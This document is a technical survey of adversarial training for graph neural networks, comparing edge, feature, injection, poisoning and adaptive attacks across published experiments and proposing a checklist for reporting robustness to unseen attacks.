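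The coefficients also suggest this. After training with the global budget alone, only $\gamma_0$, $\gamma_2$ and, to a lesser extent, $\gamma_4$ were sizeable. Gosch and colleagues interpret these as mostly the node's own information, since two steps can lead to a neighbour and back. The coefficients resemble those that GPRGNN's inventors had found on graphs whose links carry no information about the labels. The model in the Karate Club example also learned to neglect the links.

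One can also build the worst case into the mixing step and skip the search. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Graph Adversarial Diffusion Convolution*, start from the observation that models like APPNP in effect smooth the features over the graph. They let an adversary change the matrix that defines the smoothing, up to a total size $\varepsilon$, so as to make linked nodes look as different as possible. This problem has an exact solution, and after an approximation it replaces $\hat A$ with

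$$\hat A-\varepsilon\,\frac{XX^{\mathsf T}}{\|XX^{\mathsf T}\|_F}.$$

The extra term depends on how similar the nodes' features are. However, the adversary in this derivation doesn't try to cause misclassification, and it can make fractional changes to any entry, which no real attacker can do. For actual edge attacks, $\varepsilon$ is set so large that feature similarity alone determines the link weights, which makes the method closer to a filter for suspicious links than to adversarial training.

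### When to compare with a network that ignores edges

Edge attacks have no effect on an MLP, so its accuracy is the same at every budget. If a GNN's accuracy under attack falls below the MLP's, ignoring the edges would have given better predictions. The MLP is a fair baseline whenever the attacker changes only edges and the nodes have informative features. It should be trained on the same pseudo-labels as the GNN, since these carry some information from the training graph's edges.

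Gosch and colleagues include an MLP in their arXiv experiment but not in their accuracy tables for the small citation graphs, so it is unclear how much of GPRGNN's 69.0% accuracy on Cora-ML still depends on citations. The high-pass filters suggest it may not be much.

For one artificial graph, the best accuracy possible from the features alone can be calculated, and it is about 77%. The graph has the same features as those in the over-robustness experiments at $K=1.5$, but its nodes link mostly to the other class. The adversarially trained GPRGNN reaches 85.5% without an attack. With a 10% budget, it falls to 72.1% under LR-BCD and 69.0% under PR-BCD, and with a 25% budget, to 67.0% and 60.9%. It beats the ordinarily trained GPRGNN in every case, but a good MLP using only the features would beat it at both budgets.

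The MLP baseline is weaker where the links carry more of the information. Lei, Yi and colleagues (2025) found in *Robustness in Text-Attributed Graph Learning* that using neighbours improves accuracy a lot on networks of co-purchased computers and photo equipment, but little on PubMed, where a paper's text is almost enough to determine its topic. The baseline is useless on graphs without node features, such as discussion threads recorded only as who replied to whom. It is also the wrong comparison when the attacker can change features, because the MLP relies on them entirely.

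### Attention and graph transformers

GPRGNN has one weight per hop distance, so it can reduce the influence of all neighbours at a given distance but not of a single bad one. A graph attention network (GAT) computes a separate weight for each neighbour from the features of the two linked nodes, so in principle it can learn to discount a link to a very different node.

With ordinary training, GAT is often more fragile than a GCN. On Cora-ML under LR-BCD with a 25% budget, its accuracy is 27.1%, compared with 48.5% for the GCN. Gosch and colleagues write that adversarial training improves GAT but does not make it more robust than a GCN. Their tables support this only for LR-BCD, where the adversarially trained GAT ranges from 3.9 points behind the adversarially trained GCN to 0.5 ahead on four citation graphs. With PR-BCD in both training and testing, GAT beats the GCN on all four, by 3.7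 points on PubMed and 16.0 on CiteSeer, but still trails GPRGNN.

Graph transformers let every node attend to every other node, whether or not an edge connects them. Information about the edges comes from extra inputs, such as each node's number of edges or its distance from other nodes. These inputs jump when an edge is added or removed, so an attack has no useful gradient to follow. *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* (Foth, Gosch et al., 2024) makes these inputs continuous for five such models. In one of them, Graphormer, a node whose edge weights sum to 2.4 gets 60% of the learned vector for two edges plus 40% of the vector for three. An edge with weight 0.25 counts as a path of length 4, so a low-weight edge hardly shortens any distance.

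In the fake-news detection tests, each graph consists of a news item and the users who retweeted it, and the attacker adds retweets by real users taken from other graphs. With a budget of 10% of the edges, the attack cut Graphormer's accuracy on celebrity news from 98% to 38%, while random additions lowered it to about 62%. The transformers were not consistently more or less robust than a GCN. One of them, SAN, kept about 90% accuracy in the same test, but the GCN was considerably more robust than some of the others.

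Adversarial training changed the models' robustness ranking. Foth and colleagues replayed each batch of graphs several times and updated both the attack and the model's weights on every replay, much as FLAG does for features. The GCN barely benefited, but Graphormer, one of the least robust models beforehand, overtook the adversarially trained GCN by a wide margin on both political and celebrity news. They attribute this to Graphormer's freedom to choose which nodes to attend to.

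The evidence is still limited. Only one of the five transformers was trained this way, and it was tested on the same kind of injection attack used in training. The results are presented as charts, and the political collection has only 314 graphs, a fifth of them for training. Training also needs at least twice as many model evaluations as usual, multiplied by the number of graphs in a batch, so a batch of 32 needs at least 64 times as many. Attention between all pairs of nodes already limits most of these models to small graphs.

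### Models that combine a language model with a graph

When nodes come with text, as papers and product pages do, a language model can take both the text and information about the neighbours as input. *TrustGLM* (2025) applied adversarial training to two such systems, LLaGA and GraphPrompter. The training added small perturbations to the numerical inputs to the graph part of each system, using either a single gradient step or PGD, and left the edges unchanged. The test attacks did change edges, which the researchers chose by attacking a separate GCN.

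On Cora, PGD training raised GraphPrompter's accuracy under Nettack from 60.5% to 66.1%, although its clean accuracy also rose, from 67.7% to 70.7%. LLaGA's accuracy under Nettack fell from 50.0% to 36.5%. On a large product graph, both systems got significantly worse after single-step training. The difference on Cora may be due to how much of each system could adapt. Training updated the whole GNN in GraphPrompter, but in LLaGA it updated only the small component that translates graph information for the language model.

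Lei and colleagues classify the test as an evasion test in the transductive setting, a weakness it shares with the older GNN papers. In their own evasion experiments, they keep the test nodes out of training. They compare models by average rank across ten graphs, using edge changes computed on a GCN and transferred to the other models. Without any adversarial training, a language model fine-tuned on the text of each node and its neighbours withstood these changes better than most GNNs built for robustness.

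Replacing the text of 40% of the test nodes reversed the models' ranking. The fine-tuned language model and the robust GNNs lost far more performance than a plain GCN or GAT, which can still draw on the neighbours' text. Training with random noise helped only against the kind of change it imitated, so the trade-off remained. The account with three neighbours has the same problem, because the more weight its own feature gets, the fewer feature changes it takes to flip the label.

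## Testing a trained model on attacks it has not seen

Accuracy under the training attack is the least informative measure of an adversarially trained model's robustness, because training fits the weights to that attack and usually also uses it to pick the best epoch. A proper test adds a measurement for each of the four ways an attack can be new.

1. For a new search algorithm, keep the training budget and search the same perturbation set harder, with an attack optimised against the finished model.
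2. For a new budget, raise the number of edge changes in steps until it is well past the training budget, and try an attack with different local limits.
3. For a new kind of change, alter something that the training attack left alone, such as features, text or the number of nodes.
4. For a new stage, alter the graph first, run the whole training procedure on it, and measure the accuracy of the model that results.

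Only the poisoning test needs a new training run for every altered graph, which makes it the most expensive of the four.

Each result also needs baselines: ordinary training, self-training alone, and a model that ignores whatever the attacker can change. For edge attacks, that model is an MLP. For feature attacks, *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues, 2023) suggests label propagation, which uses only the links and the known labels.

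### A harder search within the same budget

In most papers on GNN defences, the attack is designed against an ordinary GCN, and the defended model is then run on the altered graph. This transferred attack is not adapted to the defence, so it may use its budget on changes that the defence was built to filter out.

To measure how much this overstates the robustness of defences, Mujkanovic and colleagues sorted 49 published defences into categories and picked seven, usually the most cited in each category, before running any experiments. The seven included Jaccard-GCN, which deletes links between nodes with dissimilar features; SVD-GCN, which keeps only the strongest spectral patterns of the adjacency matrix; GNNGuard, which weakens or drops links between nodes with dissimilar representations; and a version of Soft Median. They then designed an adaptive attack for each defence as follows.

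1. Work out where the defence acts: on the graph, during training or inside the model.
2. Try cheap attacks, such as altered graphs that fooled a similar model, or brute force.
3. Attack the defended model through its gradients, first with a single step and then with PGD.
4. If part of the defence gives no useful gradient, replace it with a smooth substitute during the search. Put the original back to measure accuracy.
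5. Replace cross-entropy with the tanh-margin loss or a similar one.
6. Tune the attack's step size and number of steps.

Brute-force search should be used more often. To attack one node, it tries every edge change at the node and its direct neighbours, keeps the most harmful one, and repeats until it reaches the limit on changes. On Cora, a node with three neighbours has about 10,800 such changes, and testing each one takes one run of the model. The search needs no gradients, so it can be used against any defence, and it was the most effective attack on single nodes in the study.

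SVD-GCN shows what a substitute can do. Most new links disappear when the defence drops the weak patterns, so ordinary attacks achieve little, and gradients through the decomposition are unstable. But the strongest eigenvectors $v_1,\dots,v_r$ have only a few large entries, and changes at those nodes survive. Mujkanovic and colleagues scored every pair of nodes by how much of a change the defence would let through:

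$$W_{ij}=\tfrac12\,(P_{ii}+P_{jj}),\qquad P=\sum_{k=1}^{r}v_kv_k^{\mathsf T}.$$

Changes at node $i$ pass through when $P_{ii}$ is near 1 and vanish when it is near 0. During the search, the attack replaces the defended matrix with $A_r+\delta A\odot W$, where $A_r$ is the clean matrix without its weak patterns and $\delta A$ holds the edge changes. The resulting attack linked its targets to nodes with many neighbours and lowered SVD-GCN's accuracy on Cora-ML below 24% by changing at most 2% of the edges.

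Li and colleagues' spectral adversarial training probably has the same weakness, because it also relies mostly on dropping the weak patterns. Mujkanovic and colleagues did not test it, so its accuracy under an adaptive attack is unknown.

To compare defences without choosing one budget, Mujkanovic and colleagues measured the area between the accuracy curve and the accuracy of an MLP:

$$\text{RAUC}=\int_0^{b_0}\big(c(b)-a_{\text{MLP}}\big)\,db.$$

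Here $c(b)$ is the accuracy after the strongest attack with budget $b$, and $b_0$ is the budget at which this accuracy falls to the MLP's accuracy, $a_{\text{MLP}}$. For attacks on single nodes, the measure was the plain area under the curve.

Adaptive attacks reduced these areas by 40% on average, and the reduction was statistically significant in 85% of cases. If accuracy falls in a straight line from the same starting point, the attacker needs 40% fewer edge changes to bring it down to the MLP's level. Against attacks on the whole test set, almost half of the defences did worse than a well-tuned undefended GCN.

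In 15 of 16 comparisons, the most effective attack on a model was the one designed for it, called an adaptive attack. Deleting links worked unusually well against GNNGuard, GRAND (which trains on randomly blanked features) and Soft Median, while SVD-GCN was vulnerable to new links at nodes that already had many. One fixed set of altered graphs therefore cannot replace an adaptive attack. Mujkanovic and colleagues published a fixed set as a minimum test, and point out that SVD-GCN would partly pass it if the set left out the graphs made for SVD-GCN. A first working adaptive attack took about half an hour for Jaccard-GCN and three days for SVD-GCN.

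Gosch and colleagues attacked their trained models adaptively, but with the same two algorithms, PR-BCD and LR-BCD, as in training. A brute-force or evolutionary search would be a more independent check.

### Another edge attack, or a larger budget

The CiteSeer experiments come closest to directly measuring how robustness carries over between edge attacks. Each model was trained with one of the two attacks at a 20% budget and tested with both at 25%. The figures are accuracies in percent.

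| Model | Training attack | Test: LR-BCD | Test: PR-BCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPRGNN | LR-BCD | 70.1 | 60.9 |
| GPRGNN | PR-BCD | 68.5 | 64.3 |
| ChebNetII | LR-BCD | 61.7 | 54.0 |
| ChebNetII | PR-BCD | 64.8 | 57.8 |
| GAT | LR-BCD | 53.7 | 51.1 |
| GAT | PR-BCD | 55.6 | 59.8 |
| GCN | LR-BCD | 56.2 | 46.1 |
| GCN | PR-BCD | 53.9 | 43.8 |
| APPNP | LR-BCD | 56.4 | 46.3 |
| APPNP | PR-BCD | 54.3 | 44.5 |

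GPRGNN does best against each attack when trained with that same attack. Under PR-BCD, training with LR-BCD instead lowers the result by 3.4 points, and under LR-BCD, training with PR-BCD instead lowers it by 1.6. The larger drop under PR-BCD is expected because, at equal global budgets, PR-BCD can produce every graph that LR-BCD can. A model trained with LR-BCD is therefore tested against a wider set of graphs than it was trained against.

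The loss from the mismatch looks bigger when compared with the gain from adversarial training. When the training and test attacks matched, adversarial training improved GPRGNN by about 6.5 points over self-training alone under each attack. Training with PR-BCD and testing with LR-BCD gained 4.8 points, and the reverse gained 3.3, so between half and three quarters of the gain carried over. These figures are rough because they come from three random splits, and the standard errors are around four or five points, more than any of the gaps due to the mismatch.

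The other four models don't show the pattern. Training with PR-BCD was better under both test attacks for ChebNetII and GAT, and training with LR-BCD was better under both for GCN and APPNP.

GPRGNN's accuracy also shows no sudden collapse once the attack exceeds the training budget:

| GPRGNN on CiteSeer | LR-BCD, 10% | LR-BCD, 25% | PR-BCD, 10% | PR-BCD, 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 58.9 | 50.8 | 55.3 | 45.9 |
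| Trained with LR-BCD at 20% | 70.4 | 70.1 | 65.3 | 60.9 |
| Trained with PR-BCD at 20% | 69.7 | 68.5 | 67.6 | 64.3 |

However, this is a mild test, since 25% is only a little more than 20%. In Lee and Park's experiments on Cora, a GCN with self-training alone did better than the adversarially trained GCNs once PR-BCD had a budget of 50%.

Robustness carries over much less well between attacks that search in different ways. Li and colleagues trained a GCN on graphs perturbed by PGD, and it improved a lot under PGD but hardly at all under Nettack. Their test was transductive and used transferred attacks, so it differs from the comparison of PR-BCD and LR-BCD in more than the choice of attack. Still, PR-BCD and LR-BCD are closely related, so a small gap between them is weak evidence about a different type of edge attack.

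### Features, injected nodes and text

Tao, Cao and colleagues (2023), whose group also developed the G-NIA attack, ran the broadest test of an adversarially trained GNN on kinds of change it was not trained on. In *IDEA*, they compared their defence of the same name with ten existing models on five graphs. One of the ten was a GCN trained with FLAG, which perturbs only node features, whereas IDEA trains on both feature and edge changes.

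The experiment used 10% of the nodes for training, 10% for validation and 80% for testing. After training, a random fifth of the test nodes were attacked. Nettack changed 20% of the edges. The other three attacks, PGD, TDGIA and G-NIA, injected new nodes, up to 20% of the original number. The attacks were grey-box and did not adapt to any defence. The table gives the percentage of attacked nodes that each model still classified correctly, averaged over ten runs. Nettack could not handle the arXiv graph.

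| Graph | Model | No attack | Nettack | PGD injection | TDGIA | G-NIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | GCN | 85.0 | 83.0 | 44.2 | 20.2 | 2.3 |
| Cora | FLAG | 85.8 | 84.8 | 60.2 | 57.2 | 64.8 |
| Cora | IDEA | 88.4 | 85.4 | 83.6 | 81.2 | 85.3 |
| CiteSeer | GCN | 73.6 | 72.6 | 52.7 | 23.0 | 15.0 |
| CiteSeer | FLAG | 74.7 | 73.6 | 60.1 | 57.5 | 68.0 |
| CiteSeer | IDEA | 82.0 | 78.8 | 76.9 | 75.9 | 79.4 |
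| Reddit | GCN | 84.9 | 84.8 | 46.0 | 24.1 | 1.0 |
| Reddit | FLAG | 86.9 | 85.5 | 72.1 | 73.1 | 76.9 |
| Reddit | IDEA | 90.8 | 89.1 | 81.6 | 81.3 | 84.2 |
| Products | GCN | 63.9 | 63.3 | 32.2 | 23.1 | 2.7 |
| Products | FLAG | 67.6 | 65.8 | 54.0 | 49.5 | 54.2 |
| Products | IDEA | 76.1 | 74.4 | 67.9 | 64.9 | 65.6 |
| arXiv | GCN | 65.3 | – | 41.1 | 33.1 | 4.6 |
| arXiv | FLAG | 61.0 | – | 24.2 | 29.3 | 11.5 |
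| arXiv | IDEA | 66.7 | – | 52.9 | 53.2 | 40.5 |

On Cora under Nettack, FLAG kept 84.8% and the undefended GCN kept 83.0%. The attack was weak in this setup, so FLAG's result is little evidence of its robustness to edge changes.

The injection attacks are much stronger. On the four smaller graphs, FLAG recovers a large part of the accuracy that a GCN loses, although it never trained on a graph with extra nodes. Under TDGIA on Cora, the GCN loses 65 points and FLAG loses 29. This partial success makes sense because an injected node harms its target through its features, and FLAG has taught the model to withstand some shift in the features it receives from neighbours. On arXiv, FLAG does better than the undefended GCN only under G-NIA. It is 17 points worse under PGD and 4 points worse under TDGIA.

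IDEA did best everywhere in the table, but it already had part of its lead without any attack. On CiteSeer it beat FLAG by 18.4 points under TDGIA and by 7.3 points with no attack. On arXiv, GARNET, a defence that repairs the graph before classifying it, came within 0.6 points of IDEA under PGD and 1.6 under TDGIA. The ranking of the other defences depended heavily on the graph. RobustGCN, which represents each node by a probability distribution, had about 80% accuracy under every attack on Cora but 5% under G-NIA on Reddit.

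Tao and colleagues say that adversarial training generalises poorly to unseen attacks. Their results support this for FLAG, but they did not test a model trained on edge changes with PGD or PR-BCD, which might do better or worse against injected nodes. Because no attack was adaptive, the figures for IDEA and FLAG are probably both too high. The evasion setup appears to be transductive, because the models train on the same clean graph that the attacker later alters.

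#### Training on injected nodes

A trainer who expects an attacker to inject nodes can include such nodes in training. Zheng, Zou and colleagues (2021) do this in *Graph Robustness Benchmark* with FGSM, a simple attack that moves every feature of the injected nodes by a fixed step in the direction that raises the loss. After a short warm-up on the clean training graph, which excludes the test nodes, each iteration adds new nodes, adjusts their features with ten FGSM steps against the current model, and then updates the model's weights using the loss on the real training nodes.

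The test attacks are FGSM itself, PGD, TDGIA, random injection, and SPEIT, which won a 2020 competition on attacking a citation network. The table shows accuracy in percent on Aminer, a citation graph with about 660,000 papers. TAGCN is a GNN whose learnable filters use information from nodes several steps away.

| Model | No attack | FGSM | PGD | SPEIT | TDGIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAT, ordinary training | 68.0 | 66.2 | 66.1 | 63.6 | 56.6 |
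| GAT, adversarial training | 67.9 | 68.0 | 68.0 | 68.0 | 67.7 |
| RobustGCN, ordinary training | 65.9 | 65.1 | 65.1 | 64.1 | 62.0 |
| RobustGCN, adversarial training | 65.8 | 65.4 | 65.4 | 64.1 | 63.6 |
| TAGCN, adversarial training | 67.1 | 66.3 | 66.3 | 63.8 | 57.2 |

Training GAT against FGSM protected it almost completely against all the other injection attacks. The effect was largest for the papers with the fewest links, about two on average. TDGIA lowered ordinary GAT's accuracy on those papers from 59.9% to 42.4%, but lowered adversarially trained GAT's accuracy only from 59.7% to 59.5%. The same training helped RobustGCN little on Aminer, but on Cora it raised the model's accuracy under TDGIA from 74.6% to 84.4%.

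TAGCN looks robust under FGSM, the attack it was trained on, but loses almost ten points of accuracy under TDGIA, where its results also varied by about five points between repetitions. Similarly, on Cora, adversarially trained GIN, a GNN that sums its neighbours' representations instead of averaging them, scored 71.6% under FGSM but 63.1% under SPEIT. Testing with only FGSM and PGD would have missed both failures.

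Zheng and colleagues argue that training with FGSM generalizes well because it also helps against other attacks. Their claim is fair for new search algorithms and, to some extent, for larger budgets. On Aminer, the training attack injected 500 nodes to target about 396,000 training papers, while the test attack injected 1,500 to target about 198,000 papers, which is six times as many nodes per target. But every attack added nodes, with the same limits on their links and features, so the benchmark does not test whether this training also protects against changed edges. Zheng and colleagues also computed every test attack on an ordinary GCN, so the flat row for GAT may be partly due to attacks made for a GCN transferring badly to it.

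#### Injected nodes that fit in

An attacker can do better without knowing the model at all. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability*, noticed that injection attacks push the features of the new nodes further and further away from those of their targets. Defences that cut links between dissimilar nodes can then remove them easily. Chen and colleagues therefore measured how well each node fits among its neighbours,

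$$h_u=\mathrm{sim}\Big(\sum_{j\in\mathcal N(u)}\frac{X_j}{\sqrt{d_j d_u}},\;X_u\Big),$$

where $\mathrm{sim}$ is the cosine similarity, $X_u$ holds the features of node $u$ and $d_u$ is its number of links. The attacker then minimises

$$\mathcal L_{\text{atk}}(f_\theta(\tilde G))-\frac{\lambda}{|V_{\text{inj}}|}\sum_{u\in V_{\text{inj}}}h_u,$$

which rewards harm to the model and also rewards injected nodes $V_{\text{inj}}$ that resemble their neighbours. With one feature per account, as in the worked example, there is no way to do both. With hundreds of features, an injected node can match its target on most of them and do its damage through the rest.

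The experiments tested 38 defended and undefended models in an inductive setting, with a GCN as the surrogate. The strongest group combined FLAG with layer normalisation, which rescales each node's representation in every layer. The next table gives the highest accuracy any model in that group reached on the targeted nodes under the TDGIA attack.

| Graph | No attack | TDGIA | TDGIA with the similarity term | MLP |
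|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers | 92.8 | 91.6 | 77.2 | 84.1 |
| arXiv | 72.1 | 71.1 | 42.5 | 52.5 |
| Aminer | 67.0 | 54.8 | 29.9 | 32.8 |
| Reddit | 97.1 | 93.6 | 88.7 | 70.7 |

The best model on arXiv loses one point under plain TDGIA and almost 30 when the attack includes the similarity term. With the term, the best model also does worse than an MLP on three of the four graphs. These are the best scores in a group of models, so no single combination with FLAG did better. The group also included layer normalisation, so the results don't show how much FLAG itself contributed. The similarity term makes the attack slightly weaker against an undefended GCN, so a tester should run the attack with and without it.

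The MLP, which ignores links, reaches 32.8% accuracy on Aminer. An adversarially trained GAT reaches 68% in the benchmark of Zheng and colleagues, so it must still rely heavily on the links, although the two experiments attack different papers in the graph.

A training attack on edges or numerical features does not alter text. Lei and colleagues found that text replacements hurt robust GNNs more than plain ones, which is a reason to include a text attack in the test. Not all of those robust GNNs were adversarially trained, so the result is not enough to judge adversarial training itself.

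### Changes made before training

To test poisoning, Tao and colleagues used Metattack to change up to 20% of the edges and then trained every model on the altered graph. The third and later columns show test accuracy in percent with 20% of the edges changed.

| Graph | GCN, clean graph | GCN | GAT | FLAG | IDEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 83.6 | 61.6 | 66.6 | 70.2 | 83.2 |
| CiteSeer | 73.3 | 60.1 | 64.3 | 64.1 | 77.8 |
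| Reddit | 84.5 | 67.9 | 72.7 | 63.7 | 88.1 |
| Products | 63.0 | 31.2 | 41.9 | 39.3 | 71.0 |

With 5% of the edges changed, FLAG does better than a GCN on all four graphs. Under heavier poisoning, its lead grows to 8.6 points on Cora, but it falls 4.2 points behind on Reddit. At that level, an undefended GAT does about as well as FLAG on CiteSeer and better on Reddit and Products. Tao and colleagues suggest that FLAG does less well against poisoning than against evasion because it trains on evasion attacks.

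There is even less evidence on edge-based adversarial training. Mujkanovic and colleagues left adversarial training out of their study, partly because it needs the clean graph. Training on perturbed versions of a tampered graph may teach the model to be consistent with the attack.

When a model is adversarially trained on a tampered graph $\tilde G$, the set of graphs searched during training can still contain the clean graph $G$. If the only limit is a global budget, the set contains $G$ whenever the budget is at least the number of changes the attacker made, because reversing those changes takes the same number of edits. But the inner search looks for the graph that increases the current model's loss the most, and nothing directs it towards $G$.

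Cost is another reason. A poisoning attacker who adapts to adversarial training has to solve

$$\max_{\tilde G\in\mathcal B(G)}\ \ell_{\text{atk}}\big(f_{\theta^*(\tilde G)}(\tilde G)\big),\qquad \theta^*(\tilde G)=\arg\min_\theta\max_{\hat G\in\mathcal B(\tilde G)}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ell\big(f_\theta(\hat G)_i,y_i\big).$$

When a poisoning attacker targets adversarial training, each step of the attacker's search involves a full training run, and each step of that run contains its own search. Metattack traces back through training to compute how the final loss depends on the edges. For 100 epochs of ordinary training, it traces back through 100 updates for each step of the poisoning attack. Adversarial training with 20 attack steps per epoch raises that to about 2,100.

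Mujkanovic and colleagues considered adversarial training against edge changes unsolved because the gains until then had come from additions such as self-training. Later work by Gosch and colleagues has weakened this argument in the case of evasion attacks, but not poisoning attacks.

A test that takes less computation is to poison the graph with an attack on an ordinary GCN and then run adversarial training on the poisoned graph. The resulting accuracy is an upper bound, because an adaptive attacker could do more damage. The tester should also retrain with several random seeds, because when Mujkanovic and colleagues attacked ProGNN, a defence that repairs the graph during training, some altered graphs did harm only if the victim model started from the same random seed as the model used in the attack.

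### Which nodes, which settings, which baseline

The same attack can look strong or weak depending on the experimental setup. Ngo and colleagues measured this in 453,461 training runs, testing seven attacks on undefended and defended models across six graphs. They attacked individual nodes in the transductive setting, both before and after training.

The choice of target nodes made a large difference. Most papers follow the original Nettack recipe of targeting the ten nodes that the model classifies with the most confidence, the ten with the least, and twenty at random. This ignores how many links a node has (its degree), and small citation graphs contain few high-degree nodes. Ngo and colleagues added the ten nodes with the highest degree and the ten with the lowest. Even without a defence, attacks changed the predicted class of only 5% to 28% of the high-degree nodes on the homophilic graphs.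 A test without such nodes makes GNNs look more vulnerable to these attacks than they are. It can also distort the measured benefit of adversarial training, which can do little for nodes that were hardly at risk.

An attack's success also depends on the hyperparameters of the model it targets. Many papers attack a GNN with fixed hyperparameters, whereas a company would tune them on validation data before deploying the model. For GIN, tuning changed the success rate of one poisoning attack by an average of 15 percentage points on the graphs where the effect was clearest. Tuned models were generally easier to attack on Cora and CiteSeer but sometimes harder on PubMed.

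Ngo and colleagues also tried a deliberately naive attack, L¹D-RND, which chooses edge changes based on the nodes' degrees and features, without gradients or a surrogate model. It was the weakest of the seven attacks against undefended models on homophilic graphs. Against defended models, it had the highest success rate in 19 of 45 evasion settings and 18 of 45 poisoning settings. Elaborate attacks that do worse than such a simple one are not a serious test of the defence, so a tester should include a naive attack as a check on the others.

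A transferred attack can also lose its advantage over simpler attacks when the victim's architecture differs from that of the model used to compute it. Ngo and colleagues used a GCN to compute PR-BCD attacks, which were among the best when the victim was also a GCN. Against three other architectures, they no longer beat FGA, a simple attack that changes the edges with the largest gradients.

GNNGuard was the best defence on the homophilic graphs. When attacks made after training changed one edge per target, they flipped an average of 5% of its predictions. On Chameleon, they flipped none, but this was because GNNGuard had removed every edge in the graph, leaving edge attacks nothing to exploit.

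This contrasts with the study by Mujkanovic and colleagues, in which GNNGuard was one of the seven defences that lost much of their reported robustness. The studies' designs explain at least part of the difference. Ngo and colleagues excluded attacks built to get around a particular defence, to model a situation in which neither side knows the other's method. They did run PR-BCD directly on the defended models and found little difference from the transferred version. But a defence that drops links below a similarity threshold gives no gradient for those links, so running a standard attack directly on the defended model may not be enough to test it. Mujkanovic and colleagues made their attacks strong by removing such obstacles.

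Results without adaptive attacks help estimate what an uninformed attacker would achieve. They are a poor basis for claims about unseen attacks, because the most dangerous unseen attack is one designed by someone who has studied the defence. Zheng and colleagues also hide the defence from their attackers, but they cite Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography, that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works.

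### A checklist for reporting

A paper or internal report on an adversarially trained GNN should include enough information to fill in every row of this table, even if some entries are "not tested".

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Training attack | Algorithm, number of steps, global and local budgets, and whether each link counts once or twice |
| Data split | Whether the test nodes and their links were in the training graph |
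| Baselines | Ordinary training, self-training alone, and an MLP with the same pseudo-labels (label propagation for feature attacks) |
| Adaptive attack | At least one search that works differently from the training attack, with its number of steps and any part of the defence replaced during the search |
| Budgets | Accuracy at several budgets, from zero to the point where the model falls below the MLP |
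| Crossed attacks | Every training attack against every test attack, including the pairs that do not match |
| Feature and text attacks | The limit on changes, and whether real data could contain such changes |
| Injection attacks | Number of new nodes, links per node and range of feature values, with and without a term that keeps them similar to their neighbours |
| Poisoning | The altered graphs, the random seeds, and whether the attacker took adversarial training into account |
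| Target nodes | How the tester chose them, and accuracy by number of links |
| Naive attack | The result of an attack that uses no gradients and no surrogate model |
| Uncertainty | The spread over random splits, next to every gain that is smaller than it |

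## Why robustness stops short of unseen attacks, and methods meant to extend it

An adversarially trained GNN can fail against a new attack for three reasons. The search during training may have missed a worse graph inside the perturbation set, the new attack may produce graphs outside that set, or the model may have overfitted to the training attack on its few labelled nodes. These problems need different fixes, because a longer search does not help with graphs outside the set, and a wider set does not make up for missing labels.

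### Worse graphs that the search missed

Write $\mathcal L(\theta,\tilde G)$ for the training loss on an altered graph, and $G_{\text{alg}}$ for the graph that the training attack finds. The optimisation gap is the difference between the true worst case and what the search found:

$$\eta(\theta)=\max_{\tilde G\in\mathcal B(G)}\mathcal L(\theta,\tilde G)-\mathcal L(\theta,G_{\text{alg}})\ \ge 0.$$

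Any other attack that stays within the same set and finds a graph $G_{\text{new}}$ therefore satisfies

$$\mathcal L(\theta,G_{\text{new}})\le\mathcal L(\theta,G_{\text{alg}})+\eta(\theta).$$

Training lowers the first term on the right but does not target $\eta$. The size of $\eta$ is also unknown, because computing it requires solving the inner maximisation exactly. If the worst-case cross-entropy sum is below $\ln 2\approx0.69$, every labelled node keeps its correct label on every graph in the set. When the search returns a loss of 0.5, this guarantee applies only if $\eta$ is below about 0.19.

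The gap can also grow during training. Each weight update lowers the loss on the graphs that the search finds, and it can do so by making harmful graphs harder to find, which is known as gradient masking. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, found a clear case with images of handwritten digits. They trained a network against changes of up to 0.3 to every pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Its first layer learned to ignore pixel values below a threshold, and since most pixels in these images are 0, small changes had almost no effect.

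An attacker can still fool the network by changing a few pixels by more than the threshold. But the gradient is zero until a pixel crosses the threshold, so PGD has no direction to follow. A network trained on three kinds of pixel change also learned to threshold pixels, and attacks that don't use gradients cut its accuracy to about 50%. The network trained only on small changes had a lower training loss under gradient-based attacks of the other two kinds than the networks trained on those attacks, because the attacks failed to find the changes that would fool it.

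The evidence for adversarially trained GNNs is less direct. Li and colleagues' PGD-trained GCN performed poorly under Nettack, which is consistent with an optimisation gap because both attacks changed edges. However, Nettack could change as many edges at each target as the target had, so some of the altered graphs may have been outside the set allowed in training. A cleaner test would run a brute-force search on the trained model with exactly the training budgets. The loss found by this search minus the loss found by the training attack is a lower bound on $\eta$.

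### Graphs outside the set

The account with three neighbours shows why a better search is not enough. The table compares the averaging classifier with one that takes the median.

| Change | Features combined | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two links to ordinary accounts | 1, 1, 1, 1, −1, −1 | 0.33 | 1 |
| One injected account with feature −10 | 1, 1, 1, 1, −10 | −1.2 | 1 |
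| Five links to ordinary accounts | four 1s, five −1s | −0.11 | −1 |

With the two added links, the mean is still positive at $(4-2)/6$, but one injected account lowers it to $(4-10)/5$ and flips the label. Using the median instead keeps the label unchanged under either attack.

However, adversarial training on edge changes gives little reason to prefer the median. As long as every feature is $+1$ or $-1$, both classifiers pick the label of the majority, with ties going to "fraudulent", so they make the same errors on every graph that edge changes can produce. Counting errors therefore cannot distinguish them, even with a perfect search and an unlimited number of edge changes.

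Of the three reasons for failure, this one has the best support in experiments on graphs. On the arXiv dataset, a GCN trained with FLAG did worse than an undefended GCN under two of three injection attacks. Li and colleagues also note that adversarial training on features perturbs each node separately and leaves the links unchanged, so the model never trains on a changed neighbourhood.

### A bound for a stronger attacker

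Dai and colleagues worked out how much the loss can rise when the attacker's set $T$ is larger than the training set $S$. They split the model into a feature extractor $h$ and a final classifier $g$, and measure how far the attacker can move the extracted features. This quantity is the variation:

$$\mathcal V(h,T)=\mathbb E\max_{x_1,x_2\in T(x)}\|h(x_1)-h(x_2)\|_2.$$

$T(x)$ contains every altered version of input $x$ that the attacker can produce. Suppose that the loss changes by at most $\rho$ per unit of change in the classifier's output, and the output by at most $\sigma$ per unit of change in the features. Then

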